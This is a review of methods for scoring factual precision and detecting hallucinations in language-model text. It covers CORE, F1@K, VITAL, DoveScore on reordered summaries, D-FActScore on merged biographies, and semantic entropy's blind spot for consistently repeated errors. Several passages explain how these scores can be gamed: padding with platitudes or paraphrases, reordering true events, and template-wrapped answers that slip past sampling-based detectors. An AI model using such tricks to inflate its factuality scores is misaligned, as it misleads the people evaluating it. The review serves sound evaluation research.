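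Ordinary text loses 4.4 points on biographies with FActScore and 12.1 points on medical answers. Some of that loss may be justified, since ordinary text also contains platitudes and nested subclaims like those about Collins. But Jiang and colleagues judged CORE by how its scores behaved and did not collect human verdicts, which they consider hard to obtain for factual precision. These results therefore don't show whether 83.4% or 71.3% is closer to the true precision of the medical answers.

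Tests of CORE also used only padding from models that had never trained against it. One option for an author who knows about CORE is to try paraphrases until its overlap rule no longer detects the overlap. The rule depends on an entailment model, and such models react strongly to small changes in wording. The three entailment models that Jiang and colleagues compared gave nearly identical scores on ordinary biographies (correlations of 0.98 or 0.99), but that comparison didn't test paraphrases written to evade detection.

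The author could also choose trivial facts that the bleached claims don't cover. "Adil Rami has played in a match" follows from his being a footballer but not from his being a person, so it would probably get a positive weight. A longer list of bleached claims would cover more of these facts, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that a language model could write it.

### Penalties for saying too little

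A model can raise its factual precision by padding its text. Min and colleagues point out that it can also do so by writing fewer facts or declining to answer more often. They found that precision falls towards the end of a biography, so a model that stops after the nationality and profession avoids the part most likely to contain errors.

A length penalty lowers the score of a text with few subclaims, which gives writers a reason to pad. Suppose the penalty multiplies precision by T / 20 when the number of subclaims, T, is below 20. A text with two safe facts would then score 10% instead of 100%, but adding eighteen platitudes would bring the score back to 100%.

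SAFE and VeriScore, the metric that Song and colleagues introduced, use a measure called F1@K, which combines precision with recall, a measure of how much the text covers. Since nobody has a complete list of the facts a good answer should contain, both metrics count supported subclaims up to a target K:

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The next table applies these formulas with K = 20 to four imaginary biographies. The CORE columns show the results if CORE removes every trivial subclaim and nothing else.

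| Biography | Precision | F1@20 | Precision with CORE | F1@20 with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 subclaims true | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| The same, plus 15 trivial truths | 80% | 89% | 50% | 33% |
| The same, plus 15 informative but irrelevant truths | 80% | 89% | 80% | 89% |
| 2 safe facts, both true | 100% | 18% | 100% | 18% |

F1@K penalizes the two-fact biography but rewards padding more than precision alone does, because each platitude now raises recall as well as precision. Paraphrases of one fact have the same effect if the splitter keeps each as a separate claim. CORE stops both kinds of padding but doesn't penalize short texts. The two methods change different parts of the calculation and could be combined, though Jiang and colleagues tested CORE only with precision.

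The choice of K strongly affects the score. *HalluLens* (2025) lists GPT-4 Turbo at 95.0% with K at 64 and 66.4% with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5% with K at 64.

SAFE bases K on the length that people prefer, while VeriScore uses the median number of claims in all the models' answers. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a model with short, direct answers therefore loses points when its competitors write at length. If half the competitors padded their answers, K would rise and the concise model's score would fall, even though its answers hadn't changed. The test prompts can also encourage longer answers. *FactAlign* (2024), like SAFE, adds a request for as many details and examples as possible.

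VeriScore's one defence against padding is that it extracts only verifiable claims about events and states. Three raters compared its claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. They complained that SAFE extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number" and split statements into overlapping pieces. VeriScore's extractor should drop a vague claim like "Adil Rami has some impact". But "Adil Rami plays football" is verifiable, and because the extractor works sentence by sentence with no later search for paraphrases, twenty versions of it could all count.

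### After CORE

CORE has not become a standard part of factuality evaluation. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the checker, and computes precision and F1 in the usual way. Later researchers have mostly tried other remedies for the problem that CORE identified.

One defense against padding is to count only the claims that matter to the question. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), including two of CORE's developers, collected model answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o falsify the most important fact in each answer. On questions with a single right answer, average FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. The answers had not been padded on purpose, but they contained 22 subclaims on average and only about four were vital to the question, so ordinary background kept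 the score high even when the main fact was wrong.

Their alternative, VITAL, has GPT-4o label each subclaim as vital, okay or less important, and calculates precision over only the vital ones. On the same questions, its score fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. Trivial padding should have little effect on the score, because a subclaim like "X is a song" is labeled less important. Repetition might still raise the score, since VITAL has no rule against counting a true vital claim several times.

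A stricter version of VITAL flags the whole answer if any vital subclaim fails, so adding repeated claims can't offset the failure. It flagged 89.5% of the falsified answers but also 45.0% of the unaltered ones. Some of those unaltered answers must have contained real errors, so the false-alarm rate is below 45%, but it could still be too high for routine use. VITAL also works less well on open-ended requests such as biographies, where GPT-4o labeled 11 of 29 subclaims vital. Its precision there fell from 82.7% to 75.4%, only slightly more than FActScore's did.

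*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead weights recall by importance, measuring how many of the facts extracted from reference material an answer covers and counting the central ones more. Platitudes no longer raise recall, but they still raise precision. If recall stays at 25% while padding lifts precision from 50% to 80%, F1 rises from 33% to 38%, whereas F1@20 would give the same padded answer 89%.

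Another remedy uses the question itself in place of CORE's list of bleached claims. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, call a sentence vacuous if a checker accepts it with only the question as evidence. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous in an answer to a question about a song. The test needs no list for each subject, so it is easier to apply to new topics than CORE. In answers by Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, 21.5% of sentences were vacuous before any training on a faithfulness score. The share reached 67.4% when Pham and colleagues trained the model on such a score with a penalty for copying. The test can still miss a sentence that repeats the one before it.

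None of these tests deals fully with the third biography in the table, whose padding is true and informative but off topic. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, report that FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all give credit for such claims. When they filtered out these claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every model that wrote long answers. Training on factual precision can encourage this padding. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), such training raised precision by 24.7 points, but the trained model won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original.

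One remedy is to filter out irrelevant claims, which CORE can optionally do by setting the weight of irrelevant subclaims to zero. However, Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance check also removes claims worth checking, which raises the score if those claims are false.

Even if a filter removed every trivial and repeated claim, the checker would still judge the remaining subclaims one at a time. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography that combines two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and an American football figure, into one. Every subclaim is relevant, informative and true of one Hanley or the other, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%.

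## True statements arranged into a false account

The Dick Hanley biography gets a perfect FActScore because the checker verifies each subclaim separately and doesn't check whether they all describe the same man. The order of events can mislead readers in a similar way. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, Mike hit Amy, they broke up, and Amy later went to the movies with John. The misleading version puts the movies first, then the blow, then the breakup. Every sentence is still true, but it now looks as if Mike hit Amy because she went out with John.

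The same reordering could change who seems to blame for a clash between police and protesters. It could also make a drug look effective, if a medical report puts the patient's recovery after the first dose instead of before it.

### Why a better checker doesn't help

Factual precision is the share of subclaims that pass, and each verdict depends only on one subclaim and the evidence, so reordering the text doesn't change the score. Both accounts of Amy and Mike score three out of three, even with a perfect checker, because all three events happened.

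Most of the defences against padding fail here because each statement is true on its own. A detector that scores a text by its worst sentence finds no bad sentence, and CORE finds no trivial or repeated claims to remove. To detect the problem, a scorer must compare at least two claims, which quickly takes a lot of computation, since a text with 22 subclaims has 231 pairs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports that none of the work it covers offers a criterion for when splitting a claim into small parts preserves its truth.

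The reordered account implies that Mike acted after the movies, because readers normally assume that a story's events happened in the order they are told unless the text signals otherwise. People read a summary to find out what happened, so it seems fair to count the implied order as part of what it claims, though one could object that the account isn't false because it never states that order. Zheng and colleagues count it when they label reordered summaries as disagreeing with their source. *SoK* makes a related distinction between what a statement strictly means and what a reader infers from it, and treats misleading inferences as a limit on what formal methods can catch.

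### Building reordered summaries

To measure how well scorers handle such texts, Zheng and colleagues built MontageLie, a benchmark of 1,303 cases. Each case starts with a source averaging about 4,200 words and a correct summary averaging about 260. The sources are literary texts in 637 cases and transcripts of television series in the other 666.

GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a chronological list of events. An algorithm shuffled the list, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary in the shuffled order. It often failed to keep that order when it received the whole list at once, so Zheng and colleagues gave it one event at a time and told it that each new event happened after those already described.

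They measured disorder by counting inversions, which are pairs of events in the wrong relative order. For n events, the degree of disorder is

D = inversions / (n(n − 1) / 2)

where the denominator is the total number of pairs. Four events make six pairs. If we number the events 1 to 4 in their true order, the sequence 2, 1, 4, 3 has two inversions (2 comes before 1, and 4 before 3), so D is 2/6, or 0.33. The sequence 4, 3, 1, 2 has five inversions and a D of 0.83. A complete reversal has a D of 1.

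Each case has four false summaries. The easy one has a D between 0.80 and 0.90, the medium one between 0.55 and 0.65, the hard one between 0.30 and 0.40, and the extreme one between 0.05 and 0.15. A lower D means less disorder, which makes a false summary harder to catch. In an extreme summary of ten events, only three to six of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order.

Two annotators, one of them an author of the study, checked 200 of the false summaries. They judged that 98.5% differed in meaning from the correct summary, 99.5% kept the events unchanged, and 96.5% read smoothly. The extreme summaries had the lowest share that differed in meaning, at 96%. The labels therefore look sound, though the annotators did not have to judge whether the new order implied a false cause. Swapping two scenes from unrelated subplots changes the chronology but may not mislead readers about anything important.

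### How the scorers did

The table gives each scorer's AUC in percent at the four levels. The last row is DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy.

| Scorer | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen-3-32B as judge | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
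| SummaC-Conv | 56.5 | 56.0 | 55.2 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-1 | 53.9 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
| FActScore | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| DoveScore | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

The best existing scorer was GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge that read the whole source and the whole summary, but it still ranked a false summary above a true one more than a third of the time. Its AUC falls as the false summary's order gets closer to the correct one, as expected if the judge is somewhat sensitive to order.

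AlignScore's AUC is about the same at every level, so its small lead over guessing probably has little to do with order. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share and cannot detect order, yet it also beats guessing by four points. A likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini wrote all the false summaries, while people wrote some of the true ones, so wording alone gives a slight clue. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that text generated by a language model may have stylistic patterns that human misinformation lacks.

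FActScore used GPT-4o-mini, the same model as the judge, but its AUC was 13.8 points lower. The difference comes from FActScore's splitting step, which discards the order of events before the model checks anything. AlignScore and SummaC split texts only into sentences, so they keep any order stated within a sentence. For example, a good entailment model could reject the false sentence "Mike hit Amy after she went to the movies with John". If a splitter cuts it into "Mike hit Amy" and "Amy went to the movies with John", both parts pass.

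The metrics also fail in different ways. FActScore gave high scores to nearly all summaries, true or false, so most reordered ones would pass. AlignScore and SummaC often gave low scores to true and false summaries alike, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to sentences being ambiguous out of context. A detector built on either would probably flag many correct summaries along with the reordered ones.

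Newer models have since superseded all the language models in this test, so the 64% result is weak evidence of what an LLM judge can do today. FActScore's result should change much less with a better model, because the method discards the information the model would need.

### Scoring the order of events

DoveScore adds order to claim-by-claim checking. A language model first splits the text into event facts, such as "Mike hit Amy", and descriptive facts, such as "Amy is a beautiful girl", which don't depend on order. It checks each fact against the source. It then arranges the events that passed in two sequences, one following the source and the other following the text. The order score is 1 − D, where D is the disorder between the two sequences. If a is the share of facts that are events, then

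DoveScore = a × event precision × order score + (1 − a) × descriptive precision

Zheng and colleagues apply this to the misleading account of Amy, with the description of her added. All four facts are true, so both precisions are 1. Two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, so the order score is 1/3. Three of the four facts are events, which makes the overall score 3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.50, whereas FActScore would give 100%.

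DoveScore's average AUC on MontageLie is 65.3%. Zheng and colleagues report a gain of "over 8%", which is 8.6 percentage points over AlignScore, the best of the existing scorers that split the text. DoveScore beats the GPT-4o-mini judge, which needs only one prompt, by about one point on average, and does slightly worse than the judge on the extreme summaries. Its main advantage over the judge is that it can identify which events are out of place.

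The problem is partly that the formula gives every pair of events equal weight. Suppose a summary has ten events and no descriptions, and its only error is that two neighbouring events are swapped, reversing cause and effect. One pair in 45 is wrong, so the summary scores 0.98. A correct summary scores lower, at 0.90, if the checker wrongly fails one event.

Padding also inflates DoveScore. If someone adds six true descriptions to the misleading account of Amy, events make up only three in ten of its facts, and the score rises from 0.50 to 0.80.

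The sorting step is another weak point, because the model has to reconstruct a chronology from thousands of words of source text. Zheng and colleagues have it sort all the events at once to save computation, and they say this step most needs research. Comparing events two at a time might be more accurate, but they didn't test that.

### Honest flashbacks

Good writers often tell events out of order, as in "Amy went to the movies with John. Months earlier, Mike had hit her and they had broken up." This account is true, even though the movies come first. A sorter that followed sentence order would give it an order score of 1/3, the same as the misleading version.

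DoveScore shouldn't make that mistake if its model reads the text correctly. Zheng and colleagues prompt the model for the chronology that the text implies, so with "months earlier" in the text, it should place the blow and the breakup before the movies, and the text should get full marks. But the model might miss a subtler signal, such as a change of tense in the middle of a long paragraph.

MontageLie can be used to test whether scorers wrongly penalise true accounts told out of order. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each correct summary with a different narrative technique, such as a flashback, and labelled the retellings as true. Existing scorers gave the originals and the retellings similar scores, so they conclude that those scorers are robust to changes in storytelling. This is unsurprising for FActScore, which ignores order. For DoveScore, they plot the distribution of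 scores but give no error rate for flashbacks, so we still don't know how often it wrongly penalises them. One could easily find out by counting how many flashback versions fall below a threshold that their originals pass.

### One biography, several people

Zheng and colleagues made their false summaries on purpose and don't estimate how often models misorder events without being told to. Merged biographies, however, do arise by accident. The Dick Hanley biography gives one man the swimmer's birth in 1936 and the football figure's death in 1970.

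To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each name and asked language models to write a biography from them. The passages for a name often covered different people, and the titles usually showed which person each passage was about.

Their remedy, D-FActScore, groups the subclaims that a reader would take to be about one person. It finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group against that page alone. If a biography reads as the life of one man, but seven of its ten subclaims are true of the swimmer and three are true only of the football figure, FActScore gives it 100% and D-FActScore gives it 70%. If the text had made clear that it was about two men, D-FActScore would have checked two groups, each against its own page, and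 given it 100% as well.

Human annotators worked out both scores for 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama beats Tulu on FActScore but loses to it on D-FActScore. Llama's biographies combined facts about 1.7 people on average but almost always read as if they described one person. Chiang and Lee noticed that Llama tended to copy sentences from the retrieved passages, and a copied sentence scores well on FActScore no matter whom it describes. A developer using FActScore to choose between the two models would therefore have picked Llama, which mixed people up more.

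An automatic version of D-FActScore, which uses GPT-3.5 to group the subclaims, ranked the three models in the same order as the human scores did, but its scores were too high. It gave Llama 86.4%, eight points above the human figure, which missed almost half of the gap between Llama's two human scores. The models are also old, and current ones may merge namesakes less often, since ChatGPT already kept most of them apart, with 2.2 recognisable biographies for every 2.3 people. Size alone didn't help much, though. Across all 500 names, the automatic score was 86.4% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 86.0% for the 13-billion one.

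D-FActScore is still an average, so one wrong date in a long biography lowers the score only slightly. It also handles only confusion about who or what a claim describes. Chiang and Lee leave false connections between true facts to future work. Their example is a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, in which both facts are true and only the "because" is false.

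### Making the relation a claim of its own

Another approach is to keep such relations when splitting the text. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts a model to list the relations within a sentence, including cause and time order, before splitting the sentence into claims. If a resulting claim keeps the "because" from the Mount Fuji sentence, an ordinary checker can reject that claim.

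That prompt works on one sentence at a time, but the order of events in Amy's story is implied across several sentences and never stated. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a procedure that might capture this order, because it restores relations of time, cause and comparison that the text omits. Applied to the misleading account, it could produce the claim "Mike hit Amy after she went to the movies with John", which the source contradicts. However, the paper used the procedure to prepare claims from answers to 85 questions about Japanese misinformation, and neither method has results on MontageLie.

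Restoring an unstated relation also requires guessing what the writer meant. A model that assumes sentences always follow the order of events will extract false claims from accurate text that contains flashbacks, while a more cautious model will miss stories whose events have been reordered. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze) describes a more general conflict between splitting text, which isolates facts, and restoring context, which adds information back to them. A claim with enough context to expose a false order is also longer, so when it fails a check, it is harder to tell which part was wrong.

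### Newer models

Nobody seems to have rerun MontageLie with stronger models. The closest test is *LongNovel* (2026), in which models judge summaries of passages from novels. The passages range from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the false summaries contain eight types of error, including errors of time and cause. GPT-5.2-chat's balanced accuracy was 78.5% on the shortest passages and 74.0% on the longest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75.5% to 67.0%, while DeepSeek-v4-flash rose from 78.5% to 83.0%.

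These figures aren't comparable with the 64.2% on MontageLie, because balanced accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a cutoff, and because many of the errors in *LongNovel* are wrong names, numbers or events that a claim-by-claim checker could also catch. The results for the longest passages come from only 100 summaries, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-chat runs from 65% to 82%. Newer models are probably better than GPT-4o-mini at noticing a false order, but *LongNovel* can't show by how much.

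*LongNovel* also tested splitting with two of these newer judges. It cut each summary into short segments, matched them to passages of the novel, and accepted the summary only if every segment passed. On passages of about 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2-chat's balanced accuracy rose only from 81% to 83%, while the older DeepSeek-v3's fell from 68% to 51%. The paper attributes this drop to the larger number of verdicts, which lets a weaker judge's mistakes accumulate.

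A judge that reads the whole text can also draw the false inference. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that truthful fragments led twelve of fourteen models to accept unsupported rumours more than 65% of the time.

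## False answers that a model repeats consistently

Entailment scorers and claim-by-claim checkers need a source, which often isn't available. Repeated-sampling detectors instead compare a model's answers with one another, so they miss a false answer that the model gives every time.

### Turning disagreement into a score

The best-known method for long answers is *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which scores each sentence of an answer by how well the model's other sampled answers support it. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists versions that compare the answers by word sequences, by similarity of meaning, or through questions about the text.

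The version that worked best asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. If six of ten samples don't support it, the sentence gets a hallucination score of 0.6. This takes a lot of computation, since a 20-sentence answer with ten samples needs 200 checks. The original test covered only 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people.

Semantic entropy is usually applied to short answers, which it groups by meaning. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, describe the procedure. An entailment model compares each sampled answer with one representative of every existing group. If the two imply each other, the answer joins that group, and if it matches no group, it starts a new one. If p(k) is the share of answers in group k, then

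semantic entropy = −(p(1) ln p(1) + p(2) ln p(2) + … + p(K) ln p(K))

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Canada. Seven answers amount to "Toronto", two to "Montreal" and one to "Vancouver". The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30. (Li, Dai and Li use base-2 logarithms, which turn 0.80 into 1.16, so a threshold for one scale doesn't carry over to the other.) High entropy is the warning here, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 nats would flag the answer.

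If all ten answers are "Toronto", they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because ln 1 is zero. Ten answers of "Ottawa", the true capital, also give an entropy of zero.

### Why more samples don't help

Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of those sizes but doesn't show which group's answer is true. The model doesn't have to give the false answer every time for all the samples to agree. If it gives that answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree in 60% of cases, and at 99% they will all agree in 90%.

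Agreement among a model's samples is still some evidence that an answer is true, which is why these detectors work at all. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its samples are unanimous on 72 of the true answers and 8 of the false ones. A unanimous answer is then true 90% of the time, compared with 80% for all answers. But the detector gives all 80 unanimous answers the same score, so it must flag all of them or none. If it accepts the 72 true answers, it also accepts the 8 false ones.

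Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They described these as a subset of hallucinations and didn't claim that semantic entropy catches false answers a model repeats consistently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the same word for nearly the opposite, errors that persist however the question is phrased. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

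The argument applies only to scores that compare a model's answers with one another. A detector that also uses the model's internal activations, or another model's answers, has more information.

### How common stable errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Larger models made markedly fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

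Tan and colleagues tested detectors on four models. The AUC of semantic entropy was between 82% and 92% when the false answers were inconsistent, and between 36% and 54% when they were self-consistent. Part of that gap comes from the design, because the self-consistent errors were selected for agreement, which semantic entropy scores as low risk. The true answers didn't have to be unanimous, so some scored as riskier than the errors, which is probably why the AUC could fall below 50%.

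Detectors that don't sample also did worse, though, and the design explains less of their drop. A score based on the probability of the answer reached only 46% to 63% on self-consistent errors. A classifier that reads the model's internal activations dropped from between 86% and 96% to between 75% and 86%. The activations evidently contain something that the answers lack, but the classifier needed outside information, in the form of labelled examples, to find it.

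The problem persists in newer models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 with seven sets of at most 200 questions each. The method's AUC ranged from 48% to 62%. Depending on the question set, 39% to 99% of hallucinated answers had samples that all fell into one group. Not all of these are stable errors, because the grouping step can also merge different answers.

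### False claims that follow false claims

In a long answer, one error can make the next ones more stable. If a biography names the wrong university, the model may then invent a professor and a thesis to match. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that semantic entropy does not detect these follow-on errors, and tests the idea on long answers from four Qwen3 models.

A version of Claude with web search checked each claim. Chakrabarti divided the unsupported claims into those that started a run of errors and those that directly followed another unsupported claim, then compared the average semantic entropy of the two groups.

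| Model | Start of a run | Follow-on claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

The detector's warning was weaker for the 10,900 follow-on false claims, which made up most of the errors, than for the 2,858 that started a run. Chakrabarti's explanation is that a false claim, once written, becomes part of the text the model continues from. The model's uncertainty about the next word jumps at the first false claim and halves within one token, while its disagreement with a larger reference model takes three to five tokens to halve.

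"Blind" overstates this result, because entropy on the follow-on claims was only about a third lower than on other unsupported claims. The table doesn't compare either group with supported claims. If those have much lower entropy still, a detector could catch many of the follow-on claims. Chakrabarti describes the comparison as mechanistic and doesn't claim to outperform any named detector. The test also relied on Claude's verdicts without a human spot check, and it included no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

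### Questions that produce stable errors

Irrelevant text before a question can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence, even if it otherwise answers that question correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) began with questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then put one of two short, unrelated passages in front of each. One passage sounds like a child asking for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, who need only half marks to pass a test and are better off guessing than leaving an answer blank.

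When an answer became wrong, Simhi and colleagues measured how certain the model was of it, using token probability and semantic entropy. They set the certainty threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model and the measure, 10% to 40% of the hallucinations still counted as certain.

Tuning a model to follow instructions raised the probabilities it assigned to its hallucinations. About 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the tuned version's had a probability of 0.9 or more. When Simhi and colleagues tried to filter out hallucinations by withholding uncertain answers, the method based on repeated sampling let the most through.

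The two passages tended to cause confident errors on the same questions, so these errors aren't just noise. For Llama on trivia questions, 27% of the confident errors found with either passage appeared with both, compared with about 4% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size. The study only tested models with at most 27 billion parameters. It also left out questions where a model has firmly learned something false, and those would add to the total.

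A false premise in the question is another likely cause. Kim and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. The follow-on claims in Chakrabarti's test come closest to measuring this effect in models, although there the model wrote the premise itself.

Common misconceptions are in principle the hardest case, because a model trained on the same mistake thousands of times is likely to repeat it. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions as a source of self-consistent errors but leave testing this to future work. Chakrabarti cites earlier findings that larger models did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. These findings make the explanation plausible but don't show how much misconceptions lower semantic entropy.

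### Different answers that land in one group

A false answer can also get a low entropy when the model answers inconsistently. If the grouping step puts different answers in the same group, the entropy calculation counts them as the same answer.

Pawar and colleagues group answers by the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. In one of their examples, the correct answer is "December 15, 2022" and the hallucinated one gives the same day in 2021. Changing one digit makes the answer false but barely changes its embedding. Grouping by entailment can also miss such errors, since the score from AlignScore, which is built on a similar model, barely changed in response to "Mari Louze".

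The highest figure for unanimous hallucinations, 99%, came from synthetic financial texts full of similar names and nearby numbers. On these texts, semantic entropy had an AUC of 49% with GPT-5.4, while a related measure that uses the similarities between answers directly, without grouping them, reached 75%. On amounts read from handwritten cheques, the two AUCs were 50% and 77%. So the answers did differ in ways related to their truth, and grouping them discarded those differences. But the second measure isn't dependable, since its AUCs with GPT-4.1-mini were only 47% on the financial texts and 58% on the cheques.

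Someone could exploit this by telling a model to answer in a long fixed template, so that the one detail that varies makes up a tiny part of each answer. Pawar and colleagues didn't test deliberate rewording, but it would probably work against embedding-based comparisons. Comparing names and numbers more accurately would fix this, but it wouldn't catch the same error repeated in ten answers.

Extra wording can also cause a false alarm on a true answer. "Ottawa, in Ontario" implies "Ottawa", but "Ottawa" alone doesn't imply Ontario, so a strict entailment test puts the two answers in separate groups, which raises the entropy.

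### Rephrasing the question

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 increased the AUC of a combined detector from 63% to 71% on one of Pawar and colleagues' question sets, but reduced the AUC from 70% to 46% on another. Rewording the question is better because it can undo the effect of a misleading phrase.

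Kim and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and tried up to 30 paraphrases, along with different instructions and sampling settings. At least one variant produced the right answer for 62% of the errors, and none did for 36%. For the remaining 2%, the model expressed uncertainty. About ten paraphrases were enough for stable results, so the method takes roughly as much compute as ordinary repeated sampling.

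A typical correctable question got the right answer for only 17% of its paraphrases with Gemma and 13% with Llama, so the 62% is not a detection rate. If one paraphrase in ten gets the right answer and the other nine repeat the same error, the entropy is 0.33 nats, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would not flag the error.

Rephrasing may still catch some of the 36%, because a model can be wrong every time in different ways. This may be why seven uncertainty-based detectors missed these persistent errors about as often as the correctable ones (34% and 36%).

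Kim and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to the prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. This single instruction reduced the share of persistent errors from 36% to 4% and raised expressions of uncertainty from 2% to 32%. The detectors missed half of the remaining persistent errors.

Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, found a check that takes even less computation, with only one extra call to the model. They asked an old GPT-3 model each question again, but started its answer with a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". True answers stayed the same 83% to 90% of the time, and false ones 33% to 48%. On the question set where it worked best, the check would have flagged 67% of the false answers and 17% of the true ones. Confident and doubtful phrases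 worked about equally well, so the effect seems to come from disturbing the model rather than from expressing doubt.

The same model answers every paraphrase of a question, so if it learned a false fact thoroughly, it will repeat that fact when the question is paraphrased well.

### Asking other models

Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

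Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score that needs only the text of the answers. They add a model's disagreement with itself to the extra disagreement it has with other models:

uncertainty = (1 − self-similarity) + (self-similarity − cross-similarity) = 1 − cross-similarity

Self-similarity is the average similarity among the model's own answers, and cross-similarity is the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. If a model always answers "Toronto", its self-similarity is 1. If the other models mostly answer "Ottawa" and the cross-similarity is 0.4, the uncertainty is 0.6. Comparing the model's answers only with each other would give an uncertainty of zero.

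Hamidieh and colleagues drew two samples from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to match a total of ten samples from one model. The combined score beat self-comparison across ten tasks. Disagreement between models separated wrong answers from right ones best where each model agreed most with itself, which is where semantic entropy fails. The method requires running five models instead of one.

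The models have to be different enough, because near-copies of one model will give the same answers, right or wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore chose models from different vendors. They also chose models of similar ability, because if a strong model answers an obscure question correctly and four weaker ones guess, the score will flag the correct answer.

Tan and colleagues' own method feeds the answer to a second model and trains a classifier on that model's activations. It then combines this classifier with the one for the first model. On self-consistent errors, AUC rose from 75–86% to 81–93%. When they trained on one question set and tested on another, it rose from 69–79% to 79–88%. They compared four second models, and the larger ones helped most. The method needs labelled data and access to both models' activations, so it can't be used with most commercial chatbots.

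Comparing models does not catch an error they share. If all five output "Toronto", the cross-similarity is 1 and the uncertainty is zero. The 9.6% overlap is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models, and the overlap could be much higher on popular misconceptions because vendors train their models on much of the same text.

### Token probabilities and training for variety

Ten identical answers can still differ in how much probability the model gave each token. Pawar and colleagues combine the average uncertainty per token with how much the model's confidence varies between samples. With GPT-5.4, this method reached an AUC of 72% on general finance and law questions, compared with 51% for semantic entropy, and 75% on a reading-comprehension set, compared with 48%. It made almost no difference on questions with several valid answers.

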